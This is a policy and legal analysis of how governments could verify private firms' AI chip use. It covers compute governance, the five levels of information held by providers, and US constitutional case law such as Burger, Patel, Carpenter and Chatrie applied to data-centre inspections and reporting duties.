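# Legal Powers and Privacy Limits in Checking How Private Firms Use AI Chips

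## What governments want to know about AI chips, and who holds the information

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that artificial intelligence depends on. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. Operators mount several chips in a server, connect thousands of servers into a cluster with fast networking, and house the cluster in a data centre, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

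These buildings do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Each such computation is called a training run. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a user. Both use computing power, usually called "compute", which is counted in operations (single additions or multiplications).

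Private companies own most of the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owner and user of a chip are often different firms. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all the compute they use from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) draws on power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates, and puts Google DeepMind's total anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so a check on all AI chips would reach many firms that train no leading model.

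Governments ask about chips for two main reasons. First, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and officials want to know where smuggled chips went. Second, some rules on AI models depend on how much compute went into them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who cannot check that number has to rely on what the developer reports.

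Compute governance means regulating AI through control over compute or knowledge of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) explains why this looks more practical than regulating data or algorithms. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs land, permits and a power connection. Whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Anyone with access can count the chips and look up how many operations a second each performs. Very few companies make advanced chips. Data and algorithms are harder to control because copying them costs almost nothing. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

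Sastry and colleagues concede that the argument has limits. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Checks on chips suit the largest models best, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, and some specialised systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

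### Five levels of information

A question about a chip may be nearly harmless, or it may go to the heart of a company's business. The possible questions fall into five levels, from least to most revealing:

1. where a chip is and who owns it;
2. who is using it;
3. how much they use it;
4. what kind of workload it runs, a workload being whatever computation a set of chips is carrying out;
5. the code, data and model weights themselves.

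*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what compute providers already know. It draws on interviews with six commercial providers and on the privacy policies of a sample of large and small ones. It covers every level except the first.

Few people besides a chip's owner know where it is. Chip makers record their sales, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the immediate buyer can be a company that assembles servers and then passes them on. A maker can learn more if its customers agree. Nvidia runs a free, voluntary service called Fleet Intelligence, in which the customer installs a small program that streams inventory, power and utilisation data to Nvidia's cloud. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. A leak of information about where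 chips are would mostly threaten physical and national security, and would do very little harm to private individuals. Cloud companies publish little about where their large sites are and how many chips they hold, so a leaked national register would show a spy or saboteur where to find them.

The provider holds the information that identifies a user, including names, billing addresses, card details, sometimes government identity documents, and the internet addresses and devices used to log in. A determined customer can fake much of this. The owner of the chips may also not know who is using them when providers rent from one another. Microsoft, for example, rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again, so those companies may know only that Microsoft is their customer. A leak of identity records is an ordinary and unpleasant data breach for a person, but a firm's name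 alone may be valuable to a rival because it shows who is buying compute and from whom.

To find out how much a customer uses, the provider can start from the bill. It charges by type of chip, number of chips and hours, and from those it can estimate the compute:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Setting it to 1 gives the maximum number of operations a group of chips could perform in a given time. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second, so 40,000 H100s running for 90 days at a third of that speed perform about 10²⁶ operations. That was the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

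Customers can hardly falsify the hours they pay for. But the total doesn't show whether they used those hours for one giant training run, a hundred small ones or a chatbot service. It also covers only one provider, so a customer could split a run among several and stay under the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would work for the largest models. If the threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times the compute, the customer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and train across all of them without anyone noticing. Their argument depends on the threshold keeping pace with the largest models and on training across distant sites staying inefficient.

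Leading developers now keep secret how much compute they use to train their models. That figure would help a competitor or a rival government work out what it would cost to reproduce a model.

Different kinds of workload leave different traces, which a provider can see without reading any content. The simplest is internet traffic. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that a cluster that serves users needs it constantly, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. Large training runs also keep the chips busy fairly steadily and produce regular patterns of communication between servers. Providers already collect power and network data to keep their clusters working properly, and some collect utilisation figures from individual chips.

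Researchers have trained classifiers on such data, and one group, using records of more than 3,000 workloads, distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and nobody was trying to hide anything. An error rate of 5% is also high when each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers can disguise a training run by making it somewhat less efficient, and recent work such as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) concentrates on classifiers that resist evasion. Competitors could learn from a leak at this level that a developer has begun a large run, months before any product appears. Very detailed measurements might also expose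 something about the customer's data.

The code, data and weights belong to the customer but are stored on the provider's machines. Providers commit not to look at them except to keep the cluster working or when the law requires it. Leaks of this material do the most damage. Weights can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and stolen copies cannot be recovered. Training data and users' conversations may contain personal information about people who have never heard of the provider.

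Some government rules depend on what data a model was trained on. The 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. A power meter cannot distinguish protein sequences from English text. To check that a developer had reported honestly, someone would need to see the data or have a trustworthy way to test it without seeing it.

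All of this assumes that the provider and the developer are separate companies. When a company such as Google trains models on its own chips, it holds the information at every level, and no outside business has records to check its account against. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection for these cases.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during processing, in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this area as shielding code and data from the operating system, from the software that divides a machine among customers, and even from the hardware's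 owner. Nvidia has built confidential computing into its AI chips since the H100.

Customers want this encryption because it removes the need to trust the provider. It also means that a provider served with a valid government order for a customer's training data has nothing readable to hand over, even if it wishes to obey. Heim and colleagues count this as an advantage, since foreign customers could then use an American cloud without fearing that the US government will compel it to open their files. For investigators, it is a partial obstacle. The provider still knows the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours used, and officials can still go to the customer, who holds the keys. The same hardware can also issue signed statements about the software it is running, known as attestation, which might let a developer prove a fact about a computation without showing its contents.

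### Five legal tools

A government that wants any of this information has to get it through some legal power, and five kinds recur.

When a company needs a licence to do something, such as export chips, the government can grant it on conditions, such as keeping certain records or allowing certain visits. These conditions bind only those who need a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls and grants the licences.

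A reporting duty requires every company of a certain kind to send in information without being asked. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers to report their largest training runs and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A closely related rule, known as know-your-customer and borrowed from banking, requires a business to verify who its customers are and may also require it to pass on what it learns.

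A demand for documents goes to one named company and usually seeks records that already exist. Cloud companies are used to such demands. Heim and colleagues cite 2022 orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a US national-security law, for access to between 42,000 and 43,996 Microsoft accounts. Orders on that scale help explain why customers abroad distrust American promises of restraint.

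BIS makes end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is at the location stated in the licence and is being used for the purpose it allows. During a visit, an inspector can count chips without logging in to anything, so visits work well for confirming location but provide much less information about use unless the inspector may also see the operator's logs.

A required hardware feature builds the check into the product. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The House committee version of March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, defines this as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Its examples include periodic on-site audits, so hardware requirements and audits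 overlap in practice. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, critics of built-in location checks compare them with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encryption hardware to which officials would have had a key.

### Four questions from 2024

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, an article for the national-security law publication Lawfare, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) raise several questions about checking how private firms use AI chips. They ask who would do the verifying, why anyone should trust them, what exactly they would collect, and how the information would stay secure. They also ask whether exposing that information to the government would violate personal privacy or proprietary interests.

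Every candidate for verifier has drawbacks. A government agency may misuse what it learns, and a compute provider earns its money from the customer it would be checking. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Any of these bodies would gather in one place information that many companies now hold separately, creating a better target for spies than any single firm's records.

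Bernabei and colleagues propose that software built into the chip should record only a few critical facts, such as snapshots of the model's weights or whether training has passed a compute threshold, and should not record the training data. Weight snapshots are far more sensitive than a yes-or-no answer about compute because they are copies of the product. If a snapshot left the chip in readable form, it would be the most damaging item on the scale to lose.

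They are also fairly hopeful that companies will cooperate, because the large AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for an international agency to verify compute. This is weak evidence, because the commitments concerned the companies' own models, and a company that volunteers information chooses what to hand over. Their other example is evidence against cooperation. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple fought the demand in court. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the court never decided whether the government could force a company to help in this way.

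Records of AI chip use can raise questions about personal privacy, corporate secrecy, or both. Privacy statutes such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect living people and put far fewer limits on data about companies. A record of the chip-hours a corporation bought last quarter may contain no personal data, but the corporation will still regard it as a trade secret.

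## What US courts allow when the government inspects a business or demands its records

Courts would decide a challenge to data-centre inspections based on earlier cases about a warehouse, a plumbing firm, a junkyard, motels and, most recently, lobster boats. Most of these cases depend on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Companies can invoke the amendment too, although courts protect offices and factories less than homes.

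A judge asks whether the government made a search and, if so, whether the search was reasonable. Police who want evidence of a crime normally need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the evidence is in the place named. An inspection to enforce a regulation is called an administrative search, and the requirements for it are looser. Inspectors need no warrant to search some kinds of business, and much of the litigation is about which kinds those are.

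### Entering the premises, or flying over them

In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court held that officials need consent or a warrant to enter the parts of a business that are closed to the public. The Court overturned the conviction of Norman See, who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse. The inspector was on a routine canvass of the city and had neither a warrant nor any reason to suspect a violation. An inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal one because, under *Camara v. Municipal Court*, decided the same day, the inspector need not suspect a violation in the particular building. The warrant can be based on reasonable standards for the whole area, such as the age of its buildings or the time since the last inspection.

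The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let federal inspectors enter almost any workplace without a warrant. In 1975 an inspector came to Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; its name had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner turned the inspector away, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant. The Court rejected the government's argument that federal labour rules already covered every such business, because close regulation was the exception among American businesses. It added that inspectors could still make surprise visits, since they can get a warrant *ex parte*, without telling the firm.

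That exception covers industries with a long history of government supervision. By 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court had recognised it for liquor, firearms and mining. *New York v. Burger* (1987) extended it to junkyards and set the test that courts still apply. Around noon on 17 November 1982, five police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. They asked for his licence and his "police book", the record of cars and parts that state law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, found that some of those items were stolen, and arrested him.

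New York's highest court struck the inspection law down, because it thought the law merely gave police a convenient way to look for stolen goods. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that an owner in a "closely regulated" industry has a reduced expectation of privacy, and that a warrantless inspection there is reasonable on three conditions:

1. the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
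2. warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work;
3. the statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it warns owners that inspections will come and limits the inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope.

New York's interest was in reducing car theft. Stolen parts pass quickly through a junkyard, so inspections had to be a surprise. The state's law also limited officers to inspecting vehicle dismantlers and related businesses during business hours, and they could examine only the records and the vehicles those records had to cover.

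In *New York v. Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that vehicle dismantlers were a "closely regulated" business, a type that can sometimes be inspected without a warrant. New York had regulated dismantlers only since 1973, but the Court treated them as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had regulated for at least 140 years. Justice Brennan warned in dissent that if dismantlers counted as closely regulated, almost any business would. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected this exception to the warrant requirement under the state constitution. A state inspection law can therefore fail even where an identical federal law would survive.

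In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for motel owners who had challenged a Los Angeles ordinance. The ordinance required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and means of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused risked six months in jail. The Court left the record-keeping duty in place, but it objected that police could arrest an operator on the spot for refusing, before any neutral person had considered whether the demand was proper. Lawyers call this kind of check precompliance review.

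The government can easily let an owner seek review before complying. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause. An owner who objects can ask a judge or an administrative law judge to quash it. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register before the hearing, the officer can guard it until then.

Los Angeles also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that in 45 years it had found only four such industries, and that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Business licences, taxes and sanitary rules did not make hotels closely regulated, since nearly every business has rules like those. Even if hotels were closely regulated, the ordinance would have failed *Burger* because it set no standard for which hotels police could search or how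 often. Little read the decision as narrowing the closely regulated exception in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, an analysis for SCOTUSblog.

These limits do not restrain an official who never enters the property. In 1978 Dow Chemical refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make a second inspection of the power plants at its 2,000-acre site in Michigan. Instead of seeking a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the site and took mapping photographs from as low as 1,200 feet. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) the Court held, five to four, that this was not a search, because the aircraft was in public airspace and the open ground between factory buildings lacks the privacy of a garden around a house. Dow complained that the law would have stopped a competitor from taking the same pictures. The majority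 considered this irrelevant because the law of unfair competition does not define the Fourth Amendment.

The majority did suggest that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellites. Anyone can now buy satellite pictures, so the caveat offers little protection against ordinary images of a data centre's cooling plant and substations. Thermal images, which would help an agency estimate how hard a data centre was working, are a harder case. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police conducted a search when they aimed a thermal imager at a house. But the Court relied heavily on the privacy of the home, so the owner of a large industrial shed could not count on the same protection.

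### Demanding the records

An agency can get most facts about chip use from paperwork. The main case on government demands for business records is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, then required them to file reports showing that they had obeyed. Two companies refused, calling the demand a fishing expedition. The Court upheld it, requiring only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand not be too indefinite, and the information be reasonably relevant. The Court also said that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, and that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

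A demand for a year of chip-hour records from one named cluster would probably meet that standard if Congress had given the agency power over the subject. Disputes over AI records are likely to be about that power, since few statutes mention training runs.

Some laws require a whole industry to supply information continually. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks record their customers' identities, keep copies of cheques, and report large cash transactions, which the Treasury defined as those over $10,000. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld these duties by six votes to three. It held that keeping a record was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to see it, and that the reports were reasonable because they covered a limited class of large transactions. The banks also objected that the law made them government agents, a complaint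 that cloud companies could revive. Justice Powell, who joined the majority, wrote separately that extending the reporting significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. By analogy, a duty to report the few largest training runs is easier to defend in court than a duty to report every GPU rental.

In those cases, the company that had to produce the information was the one objecting. Its customers have usually had no constitutional objection, because under the third-party doctrine people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber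 dials. In 1978 Congress gave some statutory protection to bank customers, but only to individuals and small partnerships.

When a developer rents chips, the bill showing how many it used, and for how long, is the provider's business record. If the Commerce Department demands the bill, the developer probably has no Fourth Amendment argument under *Miller*. The provider can still object on its own behalf, as the motel owners did in *Patel*, but it may not care enough to litigate to keep the developer's usage secret.

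*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first large exception to the third-party doctrine. Investigators had obtained wireless carriers' records of a robbery suspect's phone connections without a warrant, and the records showed roughly where he had been, day after day. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the data were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and that a person who carries a phone does not "share" its location with the carrier in the ordinary sense of the word.

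### What the Court decided in Chatrie

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google had this data because its Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

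Google first gave police an hour of anonymous location data for 19 users. Police cut the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, including those outside the circle. Police then chose three people for Google to name. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The government had argued that two hours of data were too little to count. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only when an intrusion "goes too far". The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on. The majority answered that Google had repeatedly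 prompted users to do so and had warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves switching something on.

The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful and sent that question back to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which must consider whether the warrant showed probable cause at each step and described each step precisely enough. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that the second and third steps failed because police chose whom to pursue without going back to a judge. The Fourth Circuit may also reconsider the good-faith exception, under which courts admit evidence police gathered while honestly relying on a defective warrant. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will almost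 certainly defeat Chatrie's appeal.

An AI company probably could not use *Chatrie* to keep the location of its chips secret. Kagan's reasoning depends on the phone being a stand-in for its owner, following the owner into homes, doctors' offices and political party offices. An AI chip stays in a rack, so a log of its position gives the same industrial address month after month and reveals nobody's illness or religion. A chip maker's or provider's record of where it shipped or installed the hardware looks much more like the deposit slips in *Miller*.

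*Chatrie* is more useful to a company that wants to protect what is on the chips. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. A developer's code, training data and model weights on a rented machine fit that description well. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, which filed a neutral brief in the case, says the reasoning could protect a broad range of personal data in the cloud, although *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law. But Kagan wrote about individuals, and a court might give a corporation less protection.

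Power and network measurements fall between the records in *Carpenter* and those in *Miller*. A customer does not deliberately give the provider a trace of its power use and may not know that one exists, which resembles *Carpenter*. But the trace reveals a commercial plan, not anyone's private life, which resembles *Miller*. Justice Alito complained in his *Carpenter* dissent that the majority had given lower courts no way to distinguish kinds of records, and he asked about Amazon purchases and Google searches. A judge would have the same difficulty classifying chip measurements.

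Gorsuch's approach, which no other justice joined, might suit companies better. He would drop the question of what people reasonably expect and ask whether the data are someone's "papers" or "effects". Gorsuch regarded the location records as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, and Google had promised to keep others out. One of the historical studies he cites includes commercial goods among "effects". A corporation arguing on that basis would only have to show that it owns its weights, not that they reveal anything intimate.

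### Tracking a firm's own equipment

Maine's tracking rule for lobster boats is the closest parallel to requiring a tracker on a company's chips. Federally permitted boats must carry a device that, according to Courthouse News, reports their position every minute at sea and every six hours in dock. The crew cannot turn it off. Five lobstermen sued, and in November 2025 the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the rule. Noyes (2025), in *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*, quotes the judges' description of the searches as "non-discretionary across the industry, minimally intrusive", and clear in timing and scope. ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reported in October that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the lobstermen's appeal, a refusal that sets no precedent.

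The ruling helps chip tracking less than it might appear to. The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explains that, before the appeal, the state conceded that the tracking was a search and the lobstermen conceded that their industry was closely regulated. The judges therefore went straight to *Burger*'s three conditions. A chip owner would not concede that its industry is closely regulated. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached nearly the opposite result in 2023, when it struck down a federal rule that made charter-boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico pay for continuous GPS tracking, even on personal trips. The judges found several violations of administrative law and thought the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment."

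*Thompson v. Wilson*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the Maine rule, objects that any agency could use the First Circuit's reasoning to track any closely regulated industry indefinitely and without a judge's approval. This is a fair criticism of applying *Burger* to trackers, because the police in *Burger* inspected a junkyard during business hours and then left, whereas a tracker stays in place. The objection is somewhat weaker for chips, since repeated reports from a chip that hardly ever moves reveal little more than the first one.

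A chip owner might also argue trespass. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car, and the Court held that the physical intrusion made it a search, regardless of the driver's expectation of privacy. Thompson (2026) argued in *Reply*, the lead lobsterman's last brief to the Supreme Court, that appeals courts disagree about whether this rule limits administrative searches. The trespass argument is also harder to make if the manufacturer built the tracker into the chip. The *Jones* majority distinguished *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which the suspect had accepted a container with a beeper already inside. Someone who buys a chip with a built-in tracker is in much the same position.

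Foreign buyers have even weaker grounds for a challenge. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a non-resident foreigner's property in another country. A strong constitutional challenge to chip tracking would therefore have to come from an American owner.

### When checking becomes taking

A company that loses under the Fourth Amendment can still bring a claim under the Fifth, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the property was health and safety data that Monsanto had given the EPA to register its pesticides. Monsanto said the data had cost more than $23 million to develop. Federal law let the agency use the data when considering competitors' applications and disclose some of the data to the public.

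The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had taken them depended on when Monsanto submitted them. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. The statute made no such promise before or after that period. From 1978, Monsanto also knew what the agency might do with its data and still submitted them in exchange for the right to sell pesticides.

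This gives lawmakers a slightly perverse incentive not to promise confidentiality. A promise to keep a developer's compute figures secret makes the developer more willing to hand them over, but it also strengthens the developer's claim for compensation if an agency breaks the promise. An agency may not be able to avoid such claims by calling submission voluntary. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for a grower's property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A data centre's owner would argue that running computers is like selling raisins, and the government would have to argue that the largest AI models are more like pesticides.

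In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California regulation that allowed union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held, six to three, that forcing an owner to admit outsiders is a taking even if it does no measurable harm. Without exceptions, that rule would threaten every inspection law, so the majority said the government may demand access as a condition of a permit or licence if the access is related to the risk the activity creates and roughly proportionate to it. An inspector who counts chips at a licensed site should fit within that exception, but one who copies model weights for later study might not.

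### An invented statute

Suppose Congress passed a Large Cluster Inspection Act with four provisions:

- Anyone operating a cluster with the power of at least 100,000 H100s must register it with the Commerce Department and keep a log of who uses it and for how long.
- Commerce Department officers may enter the site at any hour, without notice or a warrant.
- Inside, they may examine and copy any record or system relating to the use of the cluster.
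- Refusing them is a crime that carries up to a year in prison.

*See* established that entering a closed building is a search. To enter without a warrant, the government therefore needs the *Burger* exception, which requires it to show that running a large AI cluster is a closely regulated business.

The government's best argument is that *Burger* does not require a long history of regulation. The junkyard law was nine years old at the time of the search, and the Court relied on that law's licence requirement, compulsory record book and criminal penalties when it found the industry closely regulated. The Act also has a register, a log and penalties. The Court was concerned about junkyards because they were the main market for stolen cars, not because it thought them dangerous in themselves. The government would similarly argue that the most capable models can come only from clusters of this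 size.

The operators would cite *Patel*, in which the Court counted four closely regulated industries in 45 years and refused to let general business rules create a fifth. Data centres follow building, fire and environmental rules, as factories do. Export controls cover shipping chips abroad, not the daily running of a cluster in Virginia. Los Angeles did not argue that its inspection ordinance alone could make hotels closely regulated, and criminals' use of hotels did not make them so either. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the Act would probably send inspectors into many buildings where nobody is training a leading model.

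The operators have the stronger argument, at least while the only regulation is a register and a log. If a court disagreed, it would then consider *Burger*'s three conditions.

The government would almost certainly be able to show a substantial interest in either national security or preventing smuggling. Courts seldom reject such interests, and in *Patel* the justices assumed that an interest in accurate hotel registers might be enough.

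Whether inspections need to be warrantless is a closer question. A junkyard can sell a stolen gearbox in an afternoon, but nobody can empty a hall of 100,000 chips that fast, so an inspector who only wants to count them loses little by waiting for a warrant. An operator can, however, stop a training run and delete its logs within minutes. The government would argue that only an unannounced visit can catch this, but a visit with a warrant can also be unannounced, because an officer can get the warrant *ex parte*, without notifying the business, before setting out. The Court made this point in *Barlow's* and repeated it in *Patel*, in response to Los Angeles's concern that hotels would falsify their registers.

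The Act is weakest as a substitute for a warrant. New York's officers had to come during business hours and could look only at certain records and vehicles, while Commerce officers could come at any hour and copy anything, including a customer's model weights. The Act also doesn't determine which clusters they visit or how often. In *Patel*, the Court faulted the hotel ordinance for this kind of open discretion. The government could point out that the Court upheld the search in *Burger* even though nobody ever established why police had picked Burger's yard that day, but *Patel* is the later case.

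If clusters are not closely regulated, the ordinary rule applies and the Act fails it, because an operator who turns an officer away commits a crime before any judge has reviewed the demand. A court could strike down the entry power on its face, without waiting for an actual inspection to go wrong.

### Repairing it

The most valuable change is to add a warrant procedure for entry. Officers could apply to a judge *ex parte*, without notifying the operator, and show that the site was due for inspection under a neutral plan. They would not need to suspect the operator of anything. There is precedent for this, since Congress has accepted warrants even for international inspections of chemical plants. The process would be somewhat slower, but inspections could still be unannounced.

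Records need a separate procedure. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that the hotel ordinance could survive if it worked more like a subpoena, with review whenever a hotel objects. The Act could adopt the same approach and postpone any penalty until a judge had enforced the demand. A paper register is easy to guard, but the equivalent for a cluster would be a duty to preserve logs from the moment the subpoena arrives, ideally in a form that shows any later alteration.

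Congress should also narrow what inspectors may see. Inspectors could settle most questions about location and quantity by counting chips, reading serial numbers and comparing them with the operator's log. Code, training data and weights should require a separate warrant with specific reasons, partly because after *Chatrie* the customer may have its own claim. Fixed limits on the number of visits, or random selection under a published formula, would address the complaint that inspectors have too much discretion. Officers would still need some power to return when they had a specific reason for suspicion, and a judge could rule on that reason. A confidentiality clause would also help because courts view an inspection more favorably when the results stay with the inspectors, though the clause might require the government to pay compensation under *Monsanto*.

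The largest change would be to require a licence to operate a big cluster, with detailed safety and record-keeping conditions. Licensing would strengthen the claim that the industry is closely regulated, and it would fit the exception for permits in *Cedar Point*. But it would take a far bigger law than an inspection act, and one much harder to pass. Once the Act has a warrant procedure, the government may not need licensing.

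## Ordering AI developers to report: the Defense Production Act and the Federal Trade Commission

Two existing laws let federal agencies demand information from AI developers, although Congress has passed nothing like the Large Cluster Inspection Act. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president survey American industry, and the Biden administration used it in 2024 to question companies building the largest models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency that won *Morton Salt*, sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. Under *Morton Salt*, a company's best objection to a demand under either law is usually that it falls outside the subject Congress authorized the agency to investigate.

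### A survey power from the Korean War

The Defense Production Act is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of a manufacturer's other customers. Section 705 also lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may require reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "premises or property". The information must be necessary or appropriate to carrying out the Act, and this expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

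BIS now exercises this power on the president's behalf. Its surveys usually cover employment, suppliers, finances, production and research, often because the armed forces or NASA want to know where an industry is weak. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried the announcement of a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing. Companies must respond, but each survey normally ends with the study it supports.

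President Biden wanted something more permanent for AI. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, told the Commerce Department to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The duty to report very large clusters fell on anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one. (The order's duties on cloud companies with foreign customers were a separate scheme.)

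BIS started by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. The government has therefore used the power on AI developers at least once. The Associated Press covered the start of this reporting in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

### What the proposed rule would have collected

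BIS proposed to turn the survey into a quarterly routine in the Federal Register (2024) of 11 September. A company would have to notify BIS by email if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, and with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines.

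The order had used the same two compute figures. It set the network threshold at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre, a condition the proposed rule dropped. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, to a separate survey.

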